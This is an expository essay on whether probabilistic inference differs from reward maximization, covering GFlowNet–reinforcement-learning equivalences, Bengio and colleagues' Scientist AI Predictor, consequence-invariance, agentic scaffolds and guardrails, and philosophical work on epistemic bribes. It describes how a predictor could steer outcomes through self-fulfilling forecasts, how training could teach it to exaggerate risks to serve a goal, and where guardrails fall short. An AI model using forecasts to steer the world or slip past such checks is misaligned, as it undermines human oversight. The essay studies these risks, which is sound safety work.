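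Deleu, Nouri and colleagues extended the result in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024). They proved that the correction only has to add up to the right total over each complete path, which allows rewards for unfinished objects and other weights on the entropy bonus. They also showed that several GFlowNet losses equal reinforcement-learning losses up to a constant factor. For example, once the reward includes the correction, the widely used GFlowNet loss Trajectory Balance is proportional to the loss used in Path Consistency Learning, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm.

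One of their tests was an ordinary problem in Bayesian statistics. Given a dataset with five variables, the program had to sample from the posterior over possible graphs of how the variables depend on one another. The dataset was small enough that the researchers could calculate the exact posterior for comparison. Over 20 runs, Path Consistency Learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, approached the exact posterior in much the same way as Trajectory Balance, which Bengio's group designed for approximate Bayesian inference. With a suitable reward, the standard algorithm therefore performed this inference about as well as the specialized one.

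These results don't cover steps with random outcomes, and the extension to continuous quantities is still a conjecture. Tiapkin and colleagues also say they don't yet understand the case where the network learns the backward probabilities during training, which can speed up convergence. But the proven cases include real posteriors, so no one can tell from the training algorithm alone whether a system infers or seeks reward.

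The same kind of loss can also train a system that acts. *SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified form of Trajectory Balance to train a language model that supervises a second model. At each turn, the supervisor chooses whether to call on a stored skill, take an action or accept the answer, and receives feedback on the result. Its reward is how well the pair completes the task, and the tasks include interactive decision-making as well as mathematics and coding. Zhang and colleagues chose this loss because sampling strategies in proportion to reward keeps several good ones in use, whereas ordinary reward maximization tends to settle on one. Their system learns its backward probabilities, so the theorem of Tiapkin and colleagues does not cover it, but Zhang and colleagues also describe their objective as equivalent to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning.

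### Steps inside a computation

A defender of inference machines can accept this mathematics but argue that the "actions" of a posterior sampler are not actions in the ordinary sense. In the graph problem of Deleu and colleagues, an action adds an edge to a graph in the computer's memory. The "environment" is a rule the programmers wrote, which sets the next state to the old graph plus the new edge. The reward comes from a fixed dataset and does not depend on what anyone later does with the graph. The supervisor in *SkillFlow* differs because another system responds to its actions and the reward depends on how the task turns out.

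This answer works for the graph problem and for the server diagnosis, since naming the disk as faulty doesn't break it. But internal steps aren't a sufficient defense, because a program can also compute a plan internally. Tiapkin and colleagues tested their method on a task between these two cases. A GFlowNet assembles small molecules from building blocks, and the reward is a prediction of how well each molecule will bind to a certain protein. Every step takes place in memory, but there is no true molecule to identify, so the resulting distribution isn't a belief about anything. The reward reflects what chemists are looking for. The researchers raised it to powers as high as 16 to concentrate the samples on strong binders, much as the server program required ten good nights. The program is already selecting candidates for a property that somebody wants, whether or not a chemist goes on to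 make them.

### Evidence and desire

The molecule example suggests a better reply. The algebra requires a number for each candidate, but that number can measure either how well the candidate explains an observation or how much somebody wants it.

An auditor who arrives tomorrow and finds the server running might wonder whether the operator restarted it last night. If operators restart half of such servers, she divides 0.475 by 0.761 and gets 0.62, as the planner did. However, she has seen that the server is running, while the planner only stipulated that it would be. If she learns that she was looking at the wrong server, she has to withdraw her estimate. If the planner restarts the server and it fails anyway, he may regret the outcome, but he has no observation to withdraw, because "no failure" was his aim and he never claimed that it had happened. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that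 the "evidence" in their version of Bayes' rule is likewise an assumption, namely that the language model is optimal for the reward.

Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar distinction in their 2026 paper. They want the Predictor, the component of the Scientist AI that returns probabilities, to forecast even the effects of its own published answers, and they count this as prediction rather than choice.

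The distinction is sound, but it depends on facts outside the mathematics. The auditor and the planner could run the same program on the same inputs, and an inspector who saw only the objective and the output couldn't tell which of them was using it. The inspector would also need to know where the "observation" came from and how the 0.62 is used afterward. Korbak and colleagues divide their method into two stages, first defining the target distribution and then approximating it. An engineer's wishes enter in the first stage, and the variational inference in the second works the same way with or without them. So "trained by variational inference" describes only the second stage and leaves open whether anyone's wishes shaped the target.

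### An agent with a predictor inside it

Even a machine that only evaluates evidence can become part of a planner. Suppose a Predictor answers questions about the server, and a programmer writes a short script around it. The script queries the Predictor for the probability that the server survives if someone restarts it (0.95) and if nobody does (0.571), then carries out the action with the higher probability. The Predictor only reports the probabilities and doesn't favor either outcome. But the script and the Predictor together select an output because of the outcome it will bring about, which makes the combined system an agent.

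Bengio and colleagues concede this in the abstract of their 2026 paper, writing that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They plan to put any agency the system needs in the surrounding code, which they call the scaffold, as explicit instructions that people can audit. Their argument covers only misalignment that arises within the Predictor, not the safety of agentic scaffolds.

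One scaffold component in their design, the guardrail, acts on predicted consequences. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much a proposed output would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no output, and blocks the output if the increase reaches a threshold. Suppose the script's list of actions included cutting off all users, which would certainly keep the load down. If cutting them off raised the probability of a specified harm from 0.01 to 0.05, the log-odds would rise by 1.65, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it. Bengio and colleagues agree that the guarded system is sensitive to consequences by design, but maintain that the Predictor inside it is not.

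When the goal is in the script, anyone can read the line that compares the two probabilities, and changing the goal means editing that line instead of retraining a network. But a better Predictor makes the script a more capable planner, for good or ill, even though that line stays the same. The guardrail's comparison also assumes that withholding an output is safe, but in the server example, doing nothing leaves a 43% chance of failure. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that an agentic system needs a conservative default action.

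The goal may also be in the wording of a question, where it is harder to find than in a line of code that compares outcomes. A user could ask the Predictor the auditor's question a day early: given that the server runs through the night, did the operator restart it? The Predictor would return a probability, and a script that restarted the server with that probability would be planning by conditioning on success. The script's code would not rank one outcome above another, because the desired outcome is already assumed in the question.

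## The view that fitting beliefs differs in kind from steering the world

Bengio and colleagues make their claim only about the Predictor, not about a planner built around it. They argue that engineers can train the Predictor so that it is very unlikely to develop a preference for one outcome over another, because the effects of its predictions do not influence which Predictor the training produces. They first argued this in a 2025 paper without equations. By July 2026 they had turned the paper's central idea into a definition and proved that the Bayesian posterior satisfies it.

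### Three pillars of agency

Economists usually call something a rational agent if it acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and takes the actions with the highest expected utility. Bengio and colleagues (2025) consider this definition too narrow, since real agents maximize utility only roughly, but they keep the idea that agency is about choice. They divide agency into three "pillars", drawing on the work of the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

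According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has no affordances, or possible actions, however intelligent they are. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Their definition of goal-directedness is more unusual. It is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment, and a goal-directed agent "breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another", other things being equal.

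The rules of chess don't specify which side should win, but a chess engine breaks this symmetry by choosing moves that favor one side. Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of a goal as arbitrary in this sense, since a system could equally have had the opposite goal. They conclude that a goal-directed system needs some lasting internal state to record its goal. This is one reason their design keeps no memory between queries. The protection is limited, though, because a network's weights also persist between queries and could encode a goal.

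The Scientist AI proposal rests on the claim that an AI system needs all three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goals) to pose a serious danger of escaping human control. A highly intelligent system with many affordances but no goals would have no reason to use them in any particular direction. Because the Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, the proposal restricts both its affordances and its goals, in case one restriction fails.

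### How the Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories to explain the data and weights each one by its prior times its likelihood. The prior favors short theories, and ten extra bits of description lower a theory's prior by a factor of about a thousand. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Engineers would train it partly on artificial examples generated by the world model, so computing power, more than the supply of real data, would limit how closely it approached the right probabilities.

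The inference machine of 2025 became the "estimator" in the paper by Fornasiere and colleagues and the Predictor in the July 2026 paper. It works alongside a component that generates hypotheses and arguments. Fornasiere and colleagues do not require this generator to be neutral. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator judges them impartially, much as a proof checker can check a proof without trusting its author.

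People write to persuade, entertain or deceive, so a network that learns to continue their text may also learn to pursue those goals. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert ordinary text into records of who claimed what, which they call contextualization. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter the dataset as facts. If a vendor claims in a brochure that a server never fails, the dataset would record only that the vendor made this claim, along with its source and date. Whether the server ever fails would be an unobserved variable that the Predictor has to estimate. Many copies of the brochure would then be evidence of how the vendor advertises, but perhaps not of how reliable the server is.

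The proposed system is unfinished. The July paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, so engineers would have to train the Predictor from scratch.

### A training target with a single minimum

Bengio and colleagues write Q(y|x) for the probability that the Predictor gives to statement y in context x, and Pₙ for the posterior after n records. For the server, y is "the server fails tonight" and Pₙ gives it 0.429. Engineers adjust Q to reduce an objective J, which must satisfy

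J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

This J differs slightly from the J of the minimization theorem, whose lowest value for the server was 0.868. Subtracting 0.868 from the earlier J leaves KL(q||posterior), which meets the new requirement. The paper doesn't specify the KL divergence, and any distance measure that is zero only at the posterior would work. To reach the minimum, a Predictor must also be right on every query in a large fixed family, so being right about servers but wrong about power supplies is not enough.

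The n records stay fixed throughout a training run, so tonight's outcome has no effect on J.

Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 why the minimum has to be unique. If several answers scored equally well, the objective would not determine which one the Predictor gave, and a hidden process inside the network could use that freedom to influence events. Questions with contradictory conditions create this problem. Suppose a user asks whether the operator will lose her job, given that the server both fails tonight and runs all night. The condition has probability zero, so the formula for the answer divides zero by zero, and every number scores equally well. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system detect and reject such questions. Self-fulfilling forecasts can also allow several correct answers, and the July paper leaves the choice among them to the scaffold.

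### Why they call the posterior honest

Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". They argue that the posterior qualifies because the prior, the data and the class of models fix its answer to every question, and no utility enters the calculation. A human forecaster might work out a probability of 0.429 and then announce 0.6 so that the operator takes the danger seriously. She has a policy for reporting her belief, which the posterior lacks. The 2025 paper gives the example of a sports pundit who hedges his forecasts to protect his reputation.

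An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong. If the monitoring software's false alarm rate on quiet nights was 0.5 instead of the assumed 0.3, the right posterior would have been 0.310, and the reported 0.429 would be a mistake rather than a strategy. The posterior may also give weight to theories in which somebody is lying or sabotaging the server. Bengio and colleagues see no contradiction in this, because a distribution can describe a malicious agent without being one.

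The argument covers the calculation once someone has supplied a prior and a dataset. A person with a goal could choose either of them to push the posterior in a direction that serves that goal. Bengio and colleagues require both to be neutral and exclude deliberate manipulation from their analysis.

### Keeping consequences out of training

Training a network toward an honest posterior does not guarantee a non-agentic result, because training may stop before reaching that target. Fornasiere and colleagues describe both ends of the process as non-agentic. The network starts with random weights, which are unlikely to produce the many coordinated choices that a persistent goal would take in a complicated world. The posterior at the end of training has no goal either. The danger is that the network could be agentic at some point in between.

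Their remedy is consequence-invariance, the requirement that training must not favor a Predictor because of what its deployed predictions bring about. The July paper first states this as a plain rule. The objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep must contain no signal that rewards or selects a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether real, predicted or only desired. The vendor who kept the network whose customers had the fewest failures would break this rule.

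A vendor who selected networks for the accuracy of the forecasts they made after release could end up rewarding networks that made the world easier to predict. For example, a forecast that a server will fail might lead an operator to take it offline. If the records counted that shutdown as a failure, the forecast would look accurate.

The rule still lets the Predictor learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Observations made after release may also enter a later, larger dataset as ordinary records. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build such a system, using a two-part objective. One part trains the Predictor's explanations of the data, such as whether a disk was already failing this morning. The other trains its predictions about the future and takes those explanations as given. Errors in the second part do not affect the first, so training cannot change the explanations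 to suit a prediction. The scheme assumes that the same causal laws govern past and future.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues drew the contrast with reinforcement learning in simpler terms. They argued that a reward-maximizing agent changes the world to earn more reward, whereas training the Scientist AI changes only the network's parameters. But they noticed that a reinforcement learner trained in a simulation doesn't change the world during training either. They replied that the Scientist AI maintains many theories at once, carries nothing over between queries, and answers questions of any type, including those that serve no goal. These are real differences, but none of them shows that training could not favor an outcome. The 2026 definition is better suited to showing this because it directly concerns outcomes.

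The wording also became more careful. In an earlier version of the introduction, on LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about. In the July version, they wrote that it "is given no stake". The change replaces a claim about the finished machine with one about how engineers train it, which is the claim the formal condition can support.

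### Relabeling the future

Suppose the operator has two identical servers, A and B. A power surge tonight will hit exactly one of them, and nothing in the records makes either more likely. Suppose we now exchange A and B in every statement about tonight. A world in which the surge hits A becomes one in which it hits B, and A and B are also exchanged in the operator's reactions and the Predictor's published answers. Everything that has already happened stays the same.

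Bengio and colleagues write σ for a relabeling of this kind. It must be reversible and meet two conditions:

- Every event has the same prior probability as the event that σ exchanges it for.
- Every variable in the past keeps its value. The past includes the dataset, the causal laws and anything that could have helped to cause the data.

Such relabelings exist even when the outcomes are not equally likely. The paper represents chance by independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and any reshuffling of future bits meets both conditions. Suppose the surge depended on a draw from ten equally likely tickets, three of which meant server A. A relabeling could swap one of those three for one of the other seven. "The surge hits A" would then be a different event, but it would still cover three tickets and have probability 0.3.

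The relabeling also turns one Predictor into another. The new Predictor, σQ, answers each question as Q would answer its relabeled version. If Q gives 0.6 to a surge at A and 0.4 to a surge at B, σQ gives 0.4 and 0.6. With this notation, consequence-invariance has three definitions, each of which must hold for every σ:

| What is invariant | Condition |
|---|---|
| A predictor | Q(y\|x) = Q(σy\|σx) |
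| An objective | J(Q) = J(σQ) |
| A training process | The step from σQ to σQ′ is as likely as the step from Q to Q′ |

An invariant predictor gives A and B the same probability of being hit. An invariant objective scores a predictor that exaggerates the danger to A the same as one that exaggerates the danger to B by the same amount. An invariant process is as likely to move toward one of these predictors as it is to move toward its mirror image from the mirrored starting point. This makes exact the 2025 idea that a system with a goal breaks a symmetry, because an invariant system preserves every symmetry that the prior and the past allow.

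### Why the posterior passes and a reward fails

The proof for the posterior takes a few lines. Write P₀ for the prior and D for the dataset. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pₙ(σy|σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

The dataset lies in the past, so σ leaves it alone, and we can replace D with σD. The numerator is then the prior probability of the relabeled version of "y and x and D", and the denominator that of "x and D". Relabeling never changes a prior probability, so

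Pₙ(σy|σx) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y|x)

If the records had a prior probability of 0.01, it would split into 0.005 with a surge at A and 0.005 with a surge at B, so each posterior would be 0.5.

The property carries over from the posterior to an objective that measures distance from it. Let J be the average, over many queries, of a divergence d between Q's answer and the posterior's. Then

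J(σQ) = average of d(Q(σy|σx), Pₙ(y|x)) = average of d(Q(σy|σx), Pₙ(σy|σx)) = J(Q)

The middle step uses the result just proved. The last step holds only if training gives each query the same weight as its relabeled version, which Bengio and colleagues require.

A reward for an outcome destroys the symmetry. Suppose the operator has a single backup battery and connects it to whichever server has the higher reported probability of being hit. The battery protects that server completely, and if the reports are equal she tosses a coin. An engineer who runs his own website on server A adds a term to the objective, 0.1 times the chance that A goes down tonight. Training minimizes the total:

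| Reports for A and B | KL from the posterior | Chance that A goes down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.070 |

The predictors in the first and last rows are relabelings of each other and equally inaccurate, so an invariant objective would give them the same total. This objective gives the first predictor a better total than both the last one and the honest predictor in the middle row, so training would teach the network to exaggerate the danger to A.

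Bengio and colleagues argue for the general case in the same way. They consider two equally good predictors and an objective that favors the first because deploying it makes a preferred outcome more likely. If the preferred outcome is swapped for another of equal prior probability, the objective should favor the relabeled version of the second predictor. Invariance would require both rankings at once, so the objective cannot be invariant. They call this a claim, not a theorem, and leave the exact relation between the plain rule and the formal condition for future work.

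This result partly answers the objection that inference and reward maximization share a form. The auditor's observation that the server is running belongs to the past, so relabeling cannot change it. The planner's aim concerns the future, and relabeling can turn a reward for A's survival into a reward for B's. Evidence and desire therefore differ mathematically once someone has specified a prior and divided the variables into past and future.

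But the condition doesn't apply to what users ask. A planner who favors A can still ask an invariant Predictor what the operator did, given that A survives the night, and a planner who favors B can use the same Predictor equally well.

### A walker that follows its forecasts

The hardest cases are those in which a predictor can steer the world without losing accuracy. Bengio and colleagues give an example of a walker on a line of whole numbers, which starts at zero and moves one place left or right at each step. Before each step, the Predictor publishes a probability that the walker will go right, and the walker then goes right with that probability, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. The printed formula uses one minus the published probability instead, but this looks like a mistake, since the example depends on forecasts coming true. Any forecast between the limits is therefore correct once published,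 so a Predictor could steer the walker without making an error.

The relevant relabeling is a mirror. It reverses every future random bit, so that each step to the right becomes a step to the left, and it turns each published probability q into 1 − q. The walker's position z becomes −z. The prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely, so the mirror preserves it. An invariant Predictor must then satisfy

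Q(right at z) = Q(left at −z) = 1 − Q(right at −z)

The probabilities of going right at any position and at its mirror image therefore add up to 1, and at zero the probability is exactly 0.5. Here are four Predictors, with the probability of going right that each would publish at five positions:

| Predictor | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
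| Pulls toward 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Pulls toward 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Pulls toward 3 or −3, whichever is nearer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |

The Predictor that pulls toward 3 fails the mirror condition at positions −1 and 1, where its probabilities add up to 1.5. To bring the walker to 3 from every side, it has to push right on both sides of zero, which the condition rules out. The Predictor in the last row can bring the walker to 3 only if it would bring the walker to −3 with equal force from the other side, so which of the two the walker reaches depends on chance.

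The third row shows the exception that Bengio and colleagues point out. Zero is its own mirror image, so the condition allows pulling the walker toward it. After 100 steps, a walker that the Predictor pulls toward zero is there about 67% of the time, compared with about 8% for a walker with even forecasts. A thermostat set to a room's present temperature similarly keeps the room near that temperature.

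The mirror is centered on zero because the walker started there, and a relabeling has to leave the starting point unchanged. In this example, the condition therefore rules out steering toward a new place but permits steering that keeps things as they were. A Predictor that steers this way has no goal under the symmetry definition, since it favors neither left nor right. If agency means selecting outputs because of the outcomes they bring about, we cannot tell from the table alone whether this Predictor is an agent; we would also need to know why it publishes those forecasts.

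A second example removes the exception. The walker moves around a circle, and a random draw made after deployment decides where it starts. Relabeling that draw can turn any starting position into any other, so an invariant Predictor must publish the same probability at every position. The Predictor could make the walker drift clockwise but not stop at a particular position.

The protection therefore depends on how many relabelings a situation allows. It works against a target if relabelings map that target to other, separate outcomes that the Predictor's language can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it.

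### How far the condition reaches

Invariance depends on the prior. The mirror argument needed a prior that treated all possible forecasts alike. Suppose the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the deployed Predictor being the one that pulls toward 3. That Predictor's forecasts come true, so the posterior would agree with them. The proof that every posterior is invariant would then apply, and the same steering would count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that no definition satisfied by the posterior can avoid depending on the prior in this way.

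The condition also does not constrain predictions of outcomes that the past already settles. Suppose this morning's warning came from a disk that was already failing and will certainly bring the server down tonight. The disk's state helped to cause the data, so it belongs to the past even though nobody has inspected the disk, and no relabeling may change it. A Predictor that gave the fault a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.429 would not break any symmetry. Only its divergence from the posterior would count against it. The published answer still belongs to the future, so Bengio and colleagues consider the condition to cover any influence it has.

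Testing a finished system for this property from its behavior would be difficult. If two servers were identical, an inspector could ask the system about each and compare the answers. But real servers differ in age, load and location, so different answers might reflect good evidence. To prove a violation, the inspector would have to find a relabeling that preserves the prior over the whole world and still moves the events in question. Bengio and colleagues describe the property as a specification and expect they may eventually want a weaker version.

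A predictor can also satisfy the invariance condition and still predict badly, for example by answering 0.5 to every question. A real network will almost certainly violate the condition at the start of training, and probably later, because it will make errors about A that it doesn't make about B. These errors break the symmetry in the same way that a preference would, so we can't use the definition to distinguish errors from goals.

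For this reason Bengio and colleagues require only the objective and the training process to be invariant. The averaging argument shows that the objective can be symmetric by construction, but the training process is harder to make invariant because its updates also depend on the network, which may learn one question more easily than its mirror image. Even an invariant process can produce a Predictor that exaggerates the danger to A, as long as it is equally likely to produce one that exaggerates the danger to B. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that accidental errors will rarely combine into a dangerous pattern.

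## What philosophers say about choosing beliefs for their accuracy

A false belief and an unmet wish are both mismatches between a mind and the world. Someone with a false belief should change the belief, while someone with an unmet wish has a reason to change the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Similarly, the auditor must withdraw her estimate if she was looking at the wrong server, but the planner has nothing to withdraw when his server fails.

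### Direction of fit

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the record may contain the same words. But if the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. John Searle later sorted speech acts in a similar way. A statement should match the world, whereas an order or a promise should make the world match it.

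Some philosophers treat direction of fit as a fact about psychology. On Michael Smith's account, a person's belief tends to disappear when they perceive that it is false, while a desire tends to persist and dispose them to act. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, prefer to treat it as a claim about value. An action is good to the extent that it causes the world to satisfy a desire, and a belief is good to the extent that it is close to the truth. They imagine that God believes there is light when there is none, and this belief causes light to appear. The belief is valuable once it is true, but having caused the light adds nothing to its value.

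### Scoring beliefs

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Epistemic utility theory evaluates credences the way decision theory evaluates actions, with accuracy in place of money or happiness. James Joyce used this approach in 1998 to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Richard Pettigrew has since extended it to other norms, including the rule that a person who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance.

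A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose the server's operator has a credence of 0.6 that the server will fail tonight and 0.8 that it will not. These add up to 1.4 instead of 1, so they break the rules of probability and are called incoherent. If the server fails, her inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80, and if it survives, it is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6, her inaccuracy would be lower in both cases, at 0.72 and 0.32. Joyce proved that, for a range of such measures, every incoherent set of credences has an alternative that is more accurate whatever happens.

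A similar argument supports Bayes' rule. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, updating by this rule uniquely maximizes expected epistemic utility. Suppose the operator doesn't yet know whether the monitoring software will give a warning. If she plans to keep her credence in failure at 0.2 regardless, her expected squared error is 0.160. If she plans to follow Bayes' rule, moving to 0.429 after a warning and 0.034 without one, her expected squared error is 0.122, the lowest of any policy.

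This looks like optimization over beliefs, and it leads to the same posterior as maximizing the ELBO. But unlike the ELBO, a Brier score depends on whether the server fails. The operator doesn't know that yet, so she can only minimize the score she expects.

These proofs also assume that the truth of a proposition does not depend on anyone's credence in it. Konek and Levinstein compare this with an assumption in Leonard Savage's theory of practical decisions. Suppose someone decides each evening whether to turn on the oven. Whether he is going to eat heartily or go hungry, he would rather not pay for gas, so leaving the oven off looks better in either case. The reasoning fails because leaving the oven off makes him go hungry.

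### The Garden of Epistemic Imps

In 2013 Hilary Greaves published a case in which beliefs have effects of this kind. Emily is walking through a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby. They can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain of what she sees, x is 1 and each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. If she becomes certain that no child is there, x is 0 and all ten will come out.

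Emily knows these rules, so her best credence that any one of the ten will come out is also 1 − 0.5x. A credence that matches a chance p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Her total expected inaccuracy is therefore

(1 − x)² + 10 × (1 − x/2)(x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

| Credence in the visible child | Chance that each other child comes out | Error about the visible child | Expected error about the ten | Total |
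|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily's total inaccuracy falls steadily as her credence in the visible child drops from 1 to 0. If she adopts whichever credences will leave her most accurate, she will deny that there is a child in front of her. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Hardly anyone thinks accepting it would be rational, and Greaves argues that an accuracy-based approach cannot capture our ordinary idea of rational belief.

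The result depends on the number of other children and on the scoring rule. Denying the visible child adds 1 to Emily's penalty and removes 0.25 for each of the others, so taking the bribe improves her overall accuracy only if there are more than four of them. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence she gave to what turned out to be true. Certainty in a falsehood then carries an infinite penalty, so she would never lower her credence to 0. But she would still do best with a credence of about 0.06 in the visible child, for an expected penalty of 4.16, compared with 6.93 if she were certain the child was there. Konek and Levinstein say that, for any measure of accuracy, someone can construct a case in which taking a bribe gives the most accurate result.

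### Evaluating the state or the act

Konek and Levinstein accept the arithmetic but deny that it tells us what Emily should believe. They distinguish the act of adopting a set of credences from the state of having them. To evaluate the act, she averages the inaccuracy of the credences using the probabilities that events would have if she adopted them. To evaluate the state, she uses the probabilities that events have as things are. The difference shows up if we take three possible Emilys and ask how well each could have described her own garden, without changing the children's chances:

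| Emily's credence in the visible child | Her expected inaccuracy | Lowest possible with the chances unchanged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.125 | 1.875 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who wants accuracy by any means looks for the lowest number in the second column and takes the bribe. Konek and Levinstein in effect look for a gap of zero, which only the Emily who believes her eyes has. The bribed Emily can tell that her garden would be better described as having one child in front of her and ten more coming out. But if she switched to that description, each of the ten would have only a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her expected inaccuracy would rise to 5. That is a good reason not to switch if accuracy is all she wants, but it doesn't make her present description any better.

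Konek and Levinstein also argue that evaluating an act is a practical matter even when accuracy is the only goal. Building the Large Hadron Collider would make our beliefs more accurate, and so might reading your sister's diary, but nobody is epistemically irrational for leaving the diary closed. Such activities have norms too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* covers rules for gathering evidence as well as rules for what to believe. A person can reasonably choose an experiment because of its effect on her beliefs, but on Konek and Levinstein's view she can't defend a belief in the same way.

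One objection is that this gives up on accuracy as the goal, since the rational Emily knowingly ends up less accurate than she could have been. Konek and Levinstein reply that a man who wants his birthday present to match his partner's desires could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. Paying attention to what she already wants is less certain to produce a match, but it produces one in the right way. The reply is persuasive about gifts and probably about beliefs. However, "in the right way" adds a condition that is not in the Brier score, which depends only on the credences and the facts. The condition comes from direction of fit, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why Emily should refuse.

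A more technical difficulty is which probabilities to use when estimating accuracy. The bribed Emily is certain that there is no child in front of her. If she uses her own credences, her expected inaccuracy is 0, and under the Brier score any coherent set of credences minimizes expected inaccuracy when the expectation is calculated from those same credences. To show that she is irrational, Konek and Levinstein need a further rule that she must use the chances if she is certain that they differ from her credences. They concede in a footnote that this rule is not fully general, since a different bribe could reward her for mistaken credences about the chances themselves. Their definition of irrationality also covers anyone who ought to prefer another state given her evidence. That seems to give the right verdict on such a case, but the verdict then depends mostly on the evidence.

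Konek and Levinstein also accept that some situations leave no rational option. Suppose Alice knows that her boss will promote her if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half, and won't otherwise. Whatever her credence, she knows that the opposite extreme would be more accurate. They blame the situation rather than their theory, and point out that similar problems arise for practical choices.

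If they are right, "optimizing over beliefs" fairly describes rational belief as long as we keep the world fixed while comparing candidate beliefs. The program that fits q to this morning's warning meets that condition, but a predictor trained on outcomes it influences may not.

### Whether anyone is choosing

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, also thinks that rational people refuse such bribes, but doubts that the usual proofs are about anyone's accuracy. In her main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will succeed. Before you heard this, your credence in success conditional on the teacher's claim was 0.5, so by Bayes' rule your new credence should be 0.5.

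If you adopt a credence of 0.5, your squared error will be 0.25 whether you succeed or fail. If you adopt a credence of 1, you will certainly succeed, and if you adopt a credence of 0, you will certainly fail, so your error will be 0 in both cases. Anyone who selected a credence for the accuracy it brought about would therefore choose 0 or 1 over 0.5.

This does not contradict the theorem of Greaves and Wallace, because their formula ignores the effects of adopting a credence. If your credence starts at 0.5, the formula gives half the weight to worlds where you fail the handstand, and it scores a credence of 1 in those worlds too. The expected error for a credence of 1 is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Yet you know that your error would be 0 if you adopted a credence of 1, and the expected value of a known quantity should equal that quantity.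 Carr concludes that the formula scores credence functions as mathematical objects, rather than measuring the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs. These objects exist in every possible world, whether or not anyone there has those credences.

Konek and Levinstein use the same formula to evaluate states in ordinary cases, and regard it as a sensible way to compare a description with the world. Carr agrees that we can measure how close a credence function is to the truth in a world where nobody adopts it. But she doubts that this closeness gives anyone who aims at accurate beliefs a reason to adopt that credence function. In the handstand case, choosing by this closeness leads to a credence of 0.5, which you know will leave you less accurate than either extreme.

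The problem remains even if we stop describing belief as a choice. People can't usually decide what to believe, but Carr points out that epistemic utility theorists don't need them to, because they can use the theory to evaluate someone's beliefs from the outside. An outsider who evaluates beliefs by their results still faces the same question, because a credence of 1 in the handstand will turn out to be accurate whether or not the person chose it.

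Carr therefore thinks that epistemic utility theorists face a dilemma. If they take the effects of beliefs into account, they can say that rational belief aims at accuracy, but they lose the laws of probability and Bayes' rule. In another of her examples, you succeed at a handstand if and only if your credence in success is 0.5 or less. The most accurate credences are then 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, with a total error of 0.25. The best coherent credences, 0.5 in each, have a total error of 0.5. Michael Caie has argued from cases like this that it can be rational to violate the laws of probability.

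If they ignore the effects of beliefs, they keep the familiar rules but can no longer justify them as ways of reaching the truth. Carr prefers this option, partly because the evidence in the first handstand case is symmetrical between success and failure. It would be strange if that evidence supported complete confidence in either outcome but nothing in between. You might also have good evidence, perhaps from a brain scan, that you stay uncertain in such situations.

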